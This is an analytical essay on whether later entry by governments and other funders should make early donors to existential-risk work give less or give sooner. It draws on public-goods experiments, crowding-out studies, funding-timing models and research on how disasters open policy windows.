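Suppose the early actor values the good at 4·ln(G), so it would give 4 if it were alone. It thinks there is a 70% chance that a later actor will bring the total to 10, and a 30% chance that nobody will come. For any gift below 10, F(g) is 0.3. The early actor gives until (4/g) × 0.3 = 1, so it gives 1.2. The total is still 10 if the later actor comes, but it is 1.2 instead of 4 if nobody does.

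With this kind of value function, the gift is directly proportional to the chance that nobody else enters. It is 2 if entry is 50% likely and 0.4 if entry is 90% likely, so the forecast is very important. If the true chance that nobody else enters is 60% and the early actor believes it is 30%, it gives half as much as it should. The shortfall remains only if nobody else enters, because later funders would otherwise make it up.

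Still, cutting the gift to 1.2 isn't a mistake on these assumptions. Giving 4 would raise the expected total from 7.36 to 8.2, but it would cost 2.8 more, and 70% of the time the later actor would simply spend 2.8 less. The early actor has other uses for the money. The more serious doubt is whether a value of 4·ln(G) includes all the good's benefits to other people. A donor who ignores those benefits will give too little with or without a later actor.

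The calculation also leaves out whatever the gift achieves before anyone else arrives, like the charity's ten years of sewage testing. Suppose half the value of the good comes before a later actor could enter. The early actor is certain to be alone for that half, so its gift now counts with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.65, and it gives 2.6. The prospect of later entry should therefore reduce early giving less when the work is more urgent.

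### What happened when students played the game

People in laboratories free ride less than the givers in Varian's model. In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) had 192 students at the University of Nottingham play the game in pairs for 15 rounds, with partners reshuffled at random each round. Each player had 17 tokens. A token kept was worth 50 points, while a token put into a shared account earned points for both players, with diminishing returns. One player in each pair earned more from the account than the other. That player would have put in 15 tokens if alone, and the other player 6.

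In theory, the two players' contributions should total 15 tokens when they choose at the same time, but only 6 when the high-value player goes first and leaves the contributing to the partner. The actual averages were 14.3 and 10.2. Going in turn therefore lowered the total by 4.1 tokens, less than half the predicted drop of 9.

The leaders did not gain from going first either. High-value players should have earned 1,340 points by going first and 1,150 when both players chose at once. In fact they earned 1,203 and 1,289. Only 7% of the games they led ended with the predicted split of nothing from the leader and 6 from the follower.

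The reason seems to be that followers punished leaders who gave little. Many followers gave less than would have earned them the most, which lowered both players' earnings. They did this mainly after the leader had put in two tokens or fewer. It happened in 49% of games when the low-value player led and 9% when the high-value player did, and became more common as the students gained experience. Gächter and colleagues think the prospect of punishment was enough to make even selfish leaders contribute.

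Followers were much less inclined to reward generosity in another version, where the low-value player gained so little from the account that it would have put in only 2 tokens alone. In theory, the high-value player would therefore contribute everything, whoever went first. When high-value players went first, they did contribute nearly everything. The leaders earned 1,164 points on average and the followers 1,373. This result is discouraging for early actors who care a great deal about a problem and hope that a government that is only mildly interested will feel obliged to match them.

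The experiment is small because the students interacted, which left only four independent groups of eight in each version. In an earlier experiment by James Andreoni, Paul Brown and Lise Vesterlund, where the two players valued the good almost equally, the difference between the two orders disappeared by the end. A finance ministry is unlikely to cancel a useful programme to punish a charity for giving too little, so real early actors might find it easier to free ride than the students did.

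All these players knew exactly what the shared account was worth, but nobody knows the exact value of work on a neglected problem. In *After you*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005) paired 144 students for 18 rounds, in which each player could either take 40 pence or contribute to a shared project. Each contribution paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence, and only one of the two knew which.

A player who contributes alone to a project that pays 30 pence loses money, giving up 40 pence to get 30. But if the other player copies the contribution, each gives up 40 pence and receives 60. An informed player who goes first therefore has a reason to contribute whenever the project is worthwhile for the pair, and an uninformed player who sees the contribution has a reason to copy it.

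The students mostly behaved this way. In some sessions, pairs voted on whether to show the informed player's choice to the partner, and 81% agreed. Partners contributed 85% of the time after seeing a contribution and 4% of the time after seeing that the informed player had kept the money. Pairs who played in turn made an average of 1.15 contributions per round, out of a possible 2, compared with 0.46 for pairs who failed to agree and had to choose simultaneously.

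That comparison could overstate the benefit of going first, because pairs who fail to agree may be less cooperative to begin with. In other sessions the researchers imposed the order, and the averages were 1.09 and 0.71. That is a fairer comparison, and the increase is still about half. The followers don't seem to have been returning a favour, because in related work the same researchers found that showing the leader's choice made little difference when both players already knew what the project was worth.

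The two experiments suggest that an early gift can lower or raise later funding, depending on what the later actor knows. The gift is mostly a reason to spend less if that actor already knows what the work is worth, but it can be evidence that the work is worth funding if the actor is unsure.

### When governments pay charities

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly studied how government grants to a charity affect private donations to it. Comparing charities with and without grants can mislead because the same event can increase both kinds of funding. After a hurricane, for example, both donors and governments give more to the Red Cross, which makes it look as if grants attract donations.

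Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, dealt with this by looking for changes in grants unrelated to a charity's popularity. They used the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which affects how much public money reaches the state. They studied the tax returns of 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002, most of which provided social services such as food banks and housing. The average charity received $787,000 a year in donations and $905,000 in grants.

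A simple comparison showed donations rising by 2.5 cents for each extra dollar of grants. After the correction, they fell by about 76 cents. The margin of error is wide, from under 20 cents to over $1.30, partly because seniority in Congress explains only a little of the variation in grants.

Andreoni and Payne found that most or all of the fall in donations came from charities cutting back on fundraising. For each extra dollar of grants, charities spent about 14 cents less on fundraising. A dollar of fundraising normally brought in about $5.64, so they lost about 80 cents in donations. That is slightly more than the whole fall, so donors, if anything, became a little more generous. Depending on which kinds of charities the researchers included, reduced fundraising accounted for between about 70% and more than 100% of the fall.

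So donations fell because the charity had stopped asking, not because donors had read about the grant and decided that the charity no longer needed them. Since the charity also saved the 14 cents, it ended up about 38 cents better off for each grant dollar. An early actor who wins government support can avoid much of this loss by continuing to raise money, and Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could make this a condition of their grants.

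Later studies have found very different amounts of crowding out. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) summarises his work with Payne on more than 13,000 Canadian charities over 15 years. Donations fell by nearly the full amount of the grant, and 64% of the fall came from changes in fundraising. But people who gave directly, rather than by buying tickets to events such as gala dinners, gave more after a grant.

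Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied over 5,000 applications for large UK National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. A panel scored each application but sometimes chose a lower-scoring charity over a higher-scoring one, so the researchers could compare winners and losers of similar quality. Winning raised a charity's total income for years afterwards, and the data suggested crowding in, meaning that the grants attracted other funding. The effect was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million. Many of the grants paid for a distinct new activity, which may have given other funders something extra to support.

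Heutel reached the opposite conclusion from Andreoni and Payne with the same kind of data. He used the tax returns of almost 30,000 American charities over six years and found strong evidence that government grants crowd in donations. The studies used different charities, years and ways of isolating a grant's effect, and it is hard to say which is closer to the truth. I would not put much weight on any single estimate, including the 76 cents.

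Nearly all of this evidence is about government money reaching a charity that already has donors, whereas an early actor wants to know what a government will do after a charity has started work. Newer research has the same limitation. *Research Grants Crowding out and Crowding in Donations to Higher Education* (Gannaway, Heutel and Price, 2023) uses a record of every private gift to a large public university from 1938 to 2012 to follow donors over short periods, but it too studies how donors respond to public funding.

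Heutel is unusual in testing the reverse. His estimates suggest that governments give a charity somewhat less when its private donations rise, but they are too imprecise to rule out no effect. They also concern governments that were already funding charities. If a government has never spent anything on a problem, an early actor can only reduce its later spending, and tax returns don't show programmes that the government would otherwise have started.

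### Where the offset breaks down

In Varian's model, the follower subtracts the early gift from its own, dollar for dollar, but it can do this only if both are buying the same thing. A government that wants vaccine factories will not build fewer of them because a charity has put sensors in sewers. Even similar work may differ enough to matter. Andreoni gives the example of two disaster charities, one mainly providing food and the other medical care. Donors also get what economists call a "warm glow" from their own giving. A minister may feel something similar about opening a national laboratory, and would then build it even if a charity already had one.

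In that case the early gift hasn't reduced later spending, but it may still have lost most of its value. We can see this by changing one assumption in the earlier example. Suppose that a legislature has a 70% chance of voting a fixed budget of 10 for the problem, and that the agency must spend all of it regardless of what the early actor has done. The total is then 10 + g if the government comes and g if it doesn't, so the early actor gives until

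0.3 × 4/g + 0.7 × 4/(10 + g) = 1.

The answer is about 1.6, compared with 1.2 when the government subtracts the early gift and 4 when there is no government. Most of the reduction from 4 to 1.2 therefore comes from diminishing returns rather than from how the government reacts.

A fixed budget at least keeps the money in the field. If the charity has already paid for the sewage network, the agency can spend its 10 on protective equipment or safer laboratories. A treasury free to move the money might spend it on roads. Early actors should therefore care whether the later actor sets its budget for the whole field or for each project, and try to leave that actor something useful to buy next.

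Early work can also change the chance that the later actor enters at all. In the same example, with an early gift of 1.2, the arrival of a later actor who brings the total to 10 is worth 4·ln(10) − 4·ln(1.2), or about 8.5, to the early actor. If one more unit of early spending raised the chance of entry by ten percentage points, that effect would be worth about 0.85, nearly enough to cover the unit's cost before counting any direct good.

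Potters and colleagues describe how the philanthropist Brooke Astor gave only to projects she had visited. After one of her gifts to the New York library, three other major donors also gave, citing her generosity as their inspiration. Her gift was informative because she had looked closely at the project and had her own money at stake. An early actor on existential risk may find it harder to send such a signal. If everyone knows that a foundation would fund work on pandemics whatever the evidence, a finance ministry learns very little from its latest grant. The ministry must also believe that the foundation's goals are roughly its own, and it may not if the foundation is mainly concerned with people who will live in a thousand years.

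Finally, some projects, such as building a vaccine factory, are useless until they are complete. If no donor can afford the whole factory, each may give nothing for fear that the others won't contribute, even though they would all gain by sharing the cost. Andreoni showed in 1998 that a large enough first gift can solve this problem, because it leaves a remainder that the others are willing to pay. Similarly, professional fundraisers have a common rule of thumb that they should collect about 30% of the cost of a new building from a few large donors before they announce the campaign.

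Bracha and colleagues tested Andreoni's idea on students at the University of Pittsburgh, who played in pairs and earned nothing from a shared project unless their combined contributions reached a minimum. When the minimum was eight units, pairs completed the project 40% of the time if both players chose at the same time, and 76% of the time if one player saw the other's contribution before choosing. Players who chose in turn also earned about 27% more. They didn't contribute more on average, but they lost fewer contributions to failed projects. With a minimum of six units, which one determined player could cover, pairs completed over 80% of projects whether they chose together or in turn, and choosing in turn slightly reduced their earnings.

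A field experiment by John List and David Lucking-Reiley fits this pattern. They asked people to help a university buy $3,000 computers and told them that earlier donors had already covered 10%, 33% or 67% of the price. Contributions were six times as high when 67% was covered as when 10% was, although people may also have taken a large early gift as a sign that the project was good.

In Bracha and colleagues' experiment, leaders who gave too little put the project at risk. When the minimum was six units and the leader gave only one, the follower left the project unfinished 40% of the time. When the minimum was eight and the leader gave two, this happened 20% of the time. A charity that hopes a government will finish its vaccine factory should probably pay for more than a small first part of it.

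## Does expected entry favour acting early or waiting?

The students in those experiments lost nothing while they waited for a partner to choose. But with an existential risk, the catastrophe may come before the later actor does, which is the main reason to act early. The main reasons to wait are that money earns interest and that people usually understand a danger better when it is closer.

Suppose a danger has a 0.2% chance of destroying humanity each year, and others will remove it completely in ten years. Someone who removes it today does not change the risk in any year after the tenth. But the chance of surviving ten unprotected years is 0.998¹⁰, or about 98%, so the early actor averts about a 2% chance that humanity is destroyed.

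If nobody else ever acted, removing the same danger would avert about 18% of risk over the next century. Later actors therefore displace about nine-tenths of the early actor's effect, but that still leaves a 2% chance of saving everyone.

Most other good things lose far more of their value if someone else would have supplied them ten years later. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, uses the word "advancement" for a change that brings every later stage of human progress forward by a little. Its value is roughly

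(v_τ − v₀) × δt,

where δt is the number of years gained, v₀ is the value humanity produces in a year now, and v_τ is the value it will produce in a year at the end of its history. In effect, humanity swaps a few years like ours for a few years like its last ones. The length of its future makes no difference.

Preventing extinction, by contrast, multiplies the value of the whole future. Raising the chance of survival from 98% to 100% makes the future worth about 2% more on average, whether it lasts a thousand years or a billion. If humanity would last a million years, most of them much better than the present, moving all human progress forward by ten years would add only about 0.001%. Removing the danger ten years early is worth about 2,000 times as much.

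This works only if the danger is present during those ten years. An asteroid could hit at any time, but if nobody can build a particular pathogen before 2050, having a defence against it in 2030 rather than 2040 averts nothing. Most early actors also remove only a small part of a risk. A charity that cuts the yearly danger by a hundredth, ten years before others remove the rest, averts about 0.02%.

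### Which work gains from being early?

In his 2014 essay on timing, Ord asked what people should do in the meantime about dangers that were probably decades away. In a survey he cited, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

One consideration, *nearsightedness*, favours waiting. The further off a danger is, the less people know what form it will take or how to deal with it. Someone who spent a decade making one kind of AI safe might find that another kind mattered more, that regulation would have worked better, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. Displacement is therefore only one of several ways early research can go to waste.

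*Course setting* favours acting early, because a correction does more good the sooner it comes. If a movement is training hundreds of specialists for the wrong problem, someone who points this out in 2030 rather than 2040 saves ten years of their work. Expected entry probably strengthens this argument, since a field of fifty people can change direction more easily than a government programme with thousands of staff.

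*Self-improvement* is also more valuable when it comes early; a degree, for example, is worth more at 22 than at 60. Ord included in this category anything that permanently raises a person's or an organisation's abilities and needs little upkeep, such as political influence or a lower risk that the organisation collapses.

*Growth* means using work now to produce more work later. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement in its early years could well produce a hundred hours later, whereas ordinary investments might take two or three decades to double. His example is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give away part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined it. Ord also warned that movements grow more slowly once they have recruited the people who are easiest to reach, and that growing too fast can change a movement's values or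 break it up.

The last consideration, *serial depth*, concerns work that people have to do in order. If a problem takes six successive steps of five years each, a government that starts ten years before the deadline can't solve it in time, however much it spends. This would be a strong reason not to rely on later actors, but Ord was least sure of this consideration. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

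Ord concluded that people should spend more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that doing work early made research on specific risks worth less than a tenth as much, and work on growth or direction worth ten times as much. These are guesses at orders of magnitude, and the categories overlap. He accepted that people might need to do some research early to find out whether a risk was real, or to make the subject respectable enough for mainstream academics to join.

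Most of the work he favoured is preparatory, so it can keep its value when later actors arrive. Growth is a partial exception. If a movement spends ten years raising $10 million for a problem and a government then spends $1 billion on it, the movement has added 1% to the budget. Growth keeps more of its value when it produces something the government lacks, such as people who already understand the problem.

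Ord now expects AI to transform the world sooner than those experts did. In an interview with Wiblin in August 2026, he gave 2038 as his median date and said he could not rule out it happening within the next nine months. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) still argues for slow projects such as building new research fields. His example is a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

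### If the danger comes before the help

Postponing direct research is a mistake if there turns out to be no time left to do it. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares a case where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with one where it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Many people will get the chance to work on the late problem, but the early problem has to be solved by those who are already interested.

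He assumed that nobody knows how hard either problem is to within a factor of a thousand. Solving one might take 10 years of one researcher's time, or 10,000. This uncertainty leads to the same logarithmic returns that 80,000 Hours suggested. If a problem receives x units of work in total, the chance of success is roughly a + c·ln(x), so one more unit adds about c/x.

His direct-work model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. The value of a unit of work on the early problem, divided by its value on the late problem, is then

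(p_E / p_L) × (n_E / n_L) × (r_L / r_E).

Here p is the probability of facing each problem, n is how useful present work on it is, and r is the total work it will receive before someone has to solve it. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to guess these ratios and another he needed for a second model.

| Ratio | Median guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the early problem, relative to the late one | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
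| Usefulness of present work on the early problem, relative to the late one | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work the late problem will receive, relative to the early one | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done on the late problem, relative to the early one | 3 | 1–10 |

The usefulness ratio is above 1 because people have a better idea of what AI will look like in ten years than in fifty (nearsightedness). The model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so an extra unit of direct work does about three times as much good on the early problem as on the late one. The late problem is much more likely, but this is outweighed by how much more attention it will get from others.

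His growth model assumes that work today leads to more work later. If researchers have done 100 researcher-years of work on a problem, one more raises the total by 1%, and every later total is also 1% higher. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the final total is a thousand or a million, so the future size of the field doesn't affect the result. The boost depends on how large the added work is relative to the work already done. The late problem had received about three times as much work, so the same addition gave the early problem three times as large a boost. The value of working on the early problem relative to the late one is therefore 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes the late problem about 1.5 times as good a target.

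The models disagree because additional later actors dilute early work in the direct-work model but multiply its effect in the growth model. Imagine a field that has done 100 researcher-years of work and will have done 10,000 by the deadline. In the direct-work model, an extra researcher-year now raises the final total to 10,001, an increase of 0.01%. In the growth model, it raises the total to 10,100, an increase of 1%, which is worth about a hundred times as much.

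Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. If a government enters only because an accident forces it to, early researchers can't claim to have enlarged its budget. The growth model also assumes that the field keeps growing exponentially until the deadline. In a field that grows by 20% a year, a 1% head start is a lead of about three weeks. Once the field stops growing, three weeks of extra work is a shrinking share of the total.

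The inputs are very weak evidence. Eight people guessed the ratio of probabilities, and five guessed each of the other inputs. Combining all the lowest guesses and then all the highest gives a range of 0.12 to 153 for direct work and 0.17 to 17 for growth. The guess about probabilities also now looks too low. A ratio of 0.22 means that if AI arrived within 70 years, there was an 18% chance of its arriving by 2035, which is now only three years before Ord's median.

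Cotton-Barratt thought that neither problem was a better target than the other by several orders of magnitude, and that people were perhaps neglecting the early one. He suspected that few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

His approach also shows how to deal with entry that is likely but not certain. We should average 1/x over the possible totals, rather than averaging the totals first. In the first section's example, a government's $10 billion cut the value of an extra dollar to about one fiftieth. If the government has a 50% chance of entering, the dollar keeps about half its value. Someone who averaged the two possible budgets first would wrongly conclude that it keeps only 1/26.

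Some donors to AI safety had to choose between giving early and waiting in December 2025. They expected employees of the AI company Anthropic, many of whom cared about the same causes, to be able to sell shares worth billions of dollars within a year or two. Suppose a charity expects $1 million this year and $10 million next year, with logarithmic returns in each year. An extra dollar does ten times as much good this year as next, and no ordinary investment can make up for that difference. If the new money has only a 50% chance of arriving, an extra dollar next year is still worth only about 55% as much as one now. The donors had reason not to count on the money, because a large new fund for similar work had disappeared in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, after people had already left their jobs to start projects.

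### How much later is too late?

In 2026 people are having the same argument about much shorter periods. *Timelines to what?*, an essay about career choice, considers someone who might spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would then make them 40% more effective until 2036.

The essay uses rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for when the most important decisions about AI will be made: 15% of their total importance falls before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. Taking the degree means missing the first 15 points but adds 40% of the next 45, or 18 points, so it is narrowly worth it on these figures.

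The essay then allows for entry by assuming that many more people, including world leaders, will work on the problem if AI takes longer to arrive. It therefore gives work before 2029 a weight of three and work after 2036 a weight of one third. Studying now then loses 45 points and still gains only 18. These weights come from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay says they may be completely wrong. But the result would hold with a weight much smaller than three, because the degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years.

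Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is more sceptical. Forethought, which studies how the world might handle advanced AI, compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It agrees that with the later dates, governments and philanthropists have longer to notice that AI systems might take control from people, and may then deal with the danger well enough without the early actors.

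The early actors would also have longer to grow. The effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good and funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. Funders might also be able to hire AI systems as researchers, as many as they could afford, without having to train them.

Forethought therefore gives different advice to different people. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately can probably do the most to prevent a takeover if AI arrives early. Funders can probably do more in the 2035 case, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve a future in which humans stay in control probably have the most influence if AI takes more than ten years to arrive. Forethought calls these conclusions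 rough, and its ranking depends on guesses about how good the future would be in each case.

### Saving money for later

A donor who waits can earn interest, whereas a researcher can't save a year of work for later. In 2020 the researcher Michael Dickens modelled a donor who either spends a whole budget now or invests it and spends it in a century. In his model, humanity faces a 0.2% chance of extinction each year. Spending lowers that chance permanently, but each halving costs twice as much as the one before. Spending x times the cost of the first halving reduces the yearly risk to 0.2% / (1 + x).

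With a constant yearly risk of p, humanity lasts 1/p years on average, which here is 500 × (1 + x) years. Each unit of spending therefore adds 500 years to the average. If the donor waits, the world has an 82% chance of surviving the century, so the money has to grow enough to make up for the 18% chance that it doesn't. An annual interest rate of about 0.2% is enough. If nobody else will ever spend anything, the donor should wait whenever investments return more than that, as most do over a century.

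Dickens then assumed that the rest of the world would spend a large sum, E, in a hundred years' time. Let s₀ be the chance of surviving the century if the donor waits, and s₁ the chance if the donor gives now. In this model, giving now and giving later are equally good at the interest rate r for which

x + (s₁ − s₀)E = s₀ · x(1 + r)¹⁰⁰.

The left side is the gift plus the extra chance it creates that humanity will survive to benefit from everyone else's money. The right side is the gift after a century of interest, multiplied by the chance that anyone is alive to spend it.

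If the donor has $1 billion and the first halving costs $10 million, x is 100. Giving now raises the chance of surviving the century from 82% to 99.8%. If others will spend $100 billion, E is 10,000, and an increase of about 18 percentage points in the chance of reaching that spending is worth about 1,800 units, or eighteen times the donor's own gift. Including others' spending raises the break-even interest rate from 0.20% to 3.2%.

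| Spending by others in a century | Break-even rate if the first halving costs $10 million | Break-even rate if it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| $1 billion | 0.37% | 0.20% |
| $10 billion | 1.2% | 0.22% |
| $100 billion | 3.2% | 0.35% |
| $1 trillion | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| $10 trillion | 8.0% | 3.1% |

So a rich later actor can be a reason to act early, because early work helps humanity survive until the later actor arrives. But this depends on how much the early actor can achieve. In the right-hand column, the first halving costs $100 billion, so the donor's $1 billion lowers the yearly risk by only 1% and raises the chance of surviving the century by less than 0.2 percentage points. The donor then has almost no influence on whether the later money gets spent.

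A price of $10 million looks far too low, since Greaves and Tarsney estimate that the world already spends around $1 billion a year on existential risk. Based on this model, Dickens leaned weakly towards waiting. But he noted that research consists mostly of people's time, and wages rise as economies grow. If investments return 5% a year and wages rise by 2%, the donor can afford only about 3% more researchers each year, which is below the 3.2% break-even rate.

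Another reason to distrust the model is that every unit adds 500 years however much others have spent. Later actors therefore never make the donor's money less useful, unlike in Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model. This is because the model assumes that safety improvements last forever and that the future has no end. When Dickens assumed that each improvement lasts only a century, spending had diminishing returns and giving now was better more often. The choice then depended almost entirely on how much others would spend later. Overall, he favoured spreading donations over time at a fairly high rate, though with little confidence.

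*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens 2021) replaces the constant yearly risk with a single danger, AI, that arrives on an unknown date. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. If they haven't paid for enough research when AI arrives, everyone dies, and nobody knows in advance how much is enough.

With even odds of AI by 2050, spending under the model's best plan peaks at about 3% of the budget per year. If the median date is ten years away, the donors should spend 5% a year in the first decade. If it is a hundred years away, they should spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that.

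These rates are low partly because the donors also value any money they have left once AI has arrived. A reader objected that leftover money hardly matters compared with survival. Dickens replied that in an earlier version of the model, which counted only survival, it was also best for donors to spend faster when AI was closer. In that version, the best plan was to spend a much larger share of the budget each decade, and in some cases all of it at once.

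The model treats all donors as a single donor, so no new donor can arrive later. If one could, the existing donors would probably do better to spend faster, because they could protect against the early dates and leave the later ones to the new donor.

Dickens also ran the program for labour instead of money. He assumed a field with 1% of the capacity it needed, which could grow by 20% a year if its members only recruited and trained others. With a median arrival date for AI of 2050, the best plan the program found was to do only recruitment until 2050. This plan takes Ord's argument for growth to an extreme. A field that followed the plan would have done no safety research if AI arrived in 2035.

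### Funders who choose to be late

In Dickens's 2020 model, the outside money arrives on a fixed date. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021, revised 2024), Trammell studies when two funders of the same public good would spend their money if each could watch the other and choose. The funders differ only in patience, and the impatient one discounts future benefits at a higher rate.

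If two funders differ even slightly in patience, the impatient one can end up paying for everything until its money runs out, and the patient one for everything afterwards. The patient funder invests at first because others are already spending plenty and will leave too little for later. The impatient funder has no reason to save, since the patient one will cover the later years.

Trammell's formulas give the date of the handover. If the value of spending rises with its logarithm, the date is

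t* = ln(1 + k · (B_I δ_I) / (B_P δ_P)) / δ_I,

where B is each funder's budget, δ is the yearly rate at which it discounts the future, and I and P stand for impatient and patient. If both have to commit to a plan at the start, k is 1. If they can react to each other, k is e^(δ_P/δ_I − 1), which is smaller.

When two funders with equal budgets and discount rates of 4% and 1% commit to spending plans at the start, the patient one takes over from the impatient one after about 40 years. If they can instead react to each other, the handover comes after about 26 years, and yearly spending drops by more than half at that point. The impatient funder spends faster in this case because it knows the patient one will take over whenever it runs out. It gains by spending everything early, whereas the first mover in Varian's game gained by giving nothing.

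The funders can also reach agreements that leave both better off, but only the split matches what they would do if the game had a fixed end, however distant.

When impatient funders hold most of the money, waiting can be extremely valuable to a small patient funder, because it can spend its savings in years when almost nobody else is spending. American law requires charitable foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell shows that as a patient funder's share of all funding shrinks towards zero, such a rule can be nearly as bad for it as losing its whole budget.

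This seems to favour waiting if you care about existential risk, since people who care about distant generations are unusually patient. Yet the models of Cotton-Barratt and Dickens give reasons to act early. One difference is that the funders in Trammell's game have fixed budgets that they can spend only on public goods. An early gift can't persuade the other funder to contribute more, so the game leaves out the growth and course setting that Ord valued most.

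In the basic version of the game, spending also does good only at the moment it happens, and no catastrophe can end the game. An early gift therefore can't protect later years or help anyone survive to spend the rest of the money, as it does in Dickens's model. But Trammell shows that when funders commit to their plans at the start, the impatient one still goes first under broad conditions if the benefits are delayed, and even if the spending prevents extinction. The patient funder can protect humanity now or protect it later with more money, and it is more willing than the impatient one to accept danger today in return for greater safety later.

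That result concerns only the order in which the two funders spend. If the next ten years are by far the most dangerous, both may spend everything in that decade, the patient one slightly later than the other.

The patient funder's plan also relies on impatient funders paying for the early years. That is realistic for climate change, on which governments already spend heavily. But Dickens suggested that patient donors may already provide most or nearly all of the money aimed purely at existential risk, in which case they have to fund the early years themselves. They usually expect the later actor to be a government, which is probably less patient than they are. It will come late because it hasn't yet noticed the danger or is waiting for a warning event, not because it has been saving up.

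## How do warning events bring in governments and firms, and for how long?

Governments often act on a danger soon after it hurts people, so many early actors expect a disaster to bring them help. But plenty of disasters change little. Political scientists explain the difference partly by what was ready when the disaster struck and partly by who was organised enough to use it.

The best-known account comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government. Kingdon found that spotting a problem, looking for solutions and choosing one happen separately and in any order. Public attention jumps from one problem to another. Specialists work on proposals for years, often without anyone else noticing. Elections and changes in the national mood alter what politicians are willing to do. A major new policy needs a problem that people are worried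 about, a workable proposal and politicians with a reason to adopt it, all at the same time. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. According to Cairney and Zahariadis's *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), many windows open, but most close before anyone can use them.

A proposal usually has to be ready before the public notices the problem. Specialists circulate it, object to it and redraft it until it looks practical, affordable and acceptable to politicians, and public attention rarely lasts that long. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that once attention has turned to a problem, it is too late to start producing a solution. The people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs therefore keep a proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon was building on a 1972 paper about organisations in which solutions go "looking for issues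 to which they might be an answer", according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

Suppose an outbreak in 2034 frightens a country that has no sewage network. If a charity has already costed one and drafted the law, the health minister can announce it within a month. Otherwise, the minister appoints a committee, which reports in 2036, when voters are worried about something else. According to the Commons Library, a resource for campaigners, the window for action can also close because the problem seems to have gone away, an important official leaves, or no single proposal wins out. Having a proposal ready may keep the window open longer, because politicians tend to keep paying attention to a problem only when they know a solution exists.

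Kingdon's theory is hard to test because, once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood that came before it. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 serious applications of the theory between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, but they say few of these studies stay faithful to Kingdon's original concepts. The theory gives an early actor good reason to have a plan ready, but no estimate of how likely anyone is to adopt it.

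### Earthquakes and hurricanes

Thomas Birkland, who studied disasters, used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of these events change which issues dominate debate in their field. They can also prompt interest groups to act, and the groups then compete over how far the debate should spread. After an oil spill, for instance, the shipping company would rather discuss one crew's mistake than the design of every tanker.

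Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes is especially useful because both destroy whole neighbourhoods and attract television coverage. His lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare list the main subjects that witnesses raised before Congress. Witnesses discussing a particular earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief, while those discussing earthquakes in general talked mainly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which Congress created in 1977 to support research and safer building. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular hurricane.

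Birkland's explanation is that an organised group of scientists and engineers wanted the government to reduce the damage from future earthquakes. They kept working between disasters, so when an earthquake put the subject on the political agenda, they could use the attention to get laws passed. No comparable group worked on hurricanes, and the attention hurricanes drew led mostly to help for the latest victims.

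This is encouraging for early actors, since they can build such a group before anything happens. But the two hazards differ in other ways. Hurricanes come every year, with days of warning, so people may feel they already know what to do. Experts may also find it easier to organise around a problem that the government is already inclined to fund, in which case the group is partly a result of official interest.

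### What voters reward

Another reason for politicians to prefer relief is that it wins votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares votes in nearly every United States county, over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, with what the federal government had spent there in the previous three years on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. The study tracks changes within each county and allows for national swings, so lasting differences between counties, such as wealth or a coastal location, could not produce the result.

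When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Healy and Malhotra detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending, and the margin of error rules out an effect nearly as large as that of relief. Finishing a project within a single presidential term, when the president could still claim the credit, made no difference.

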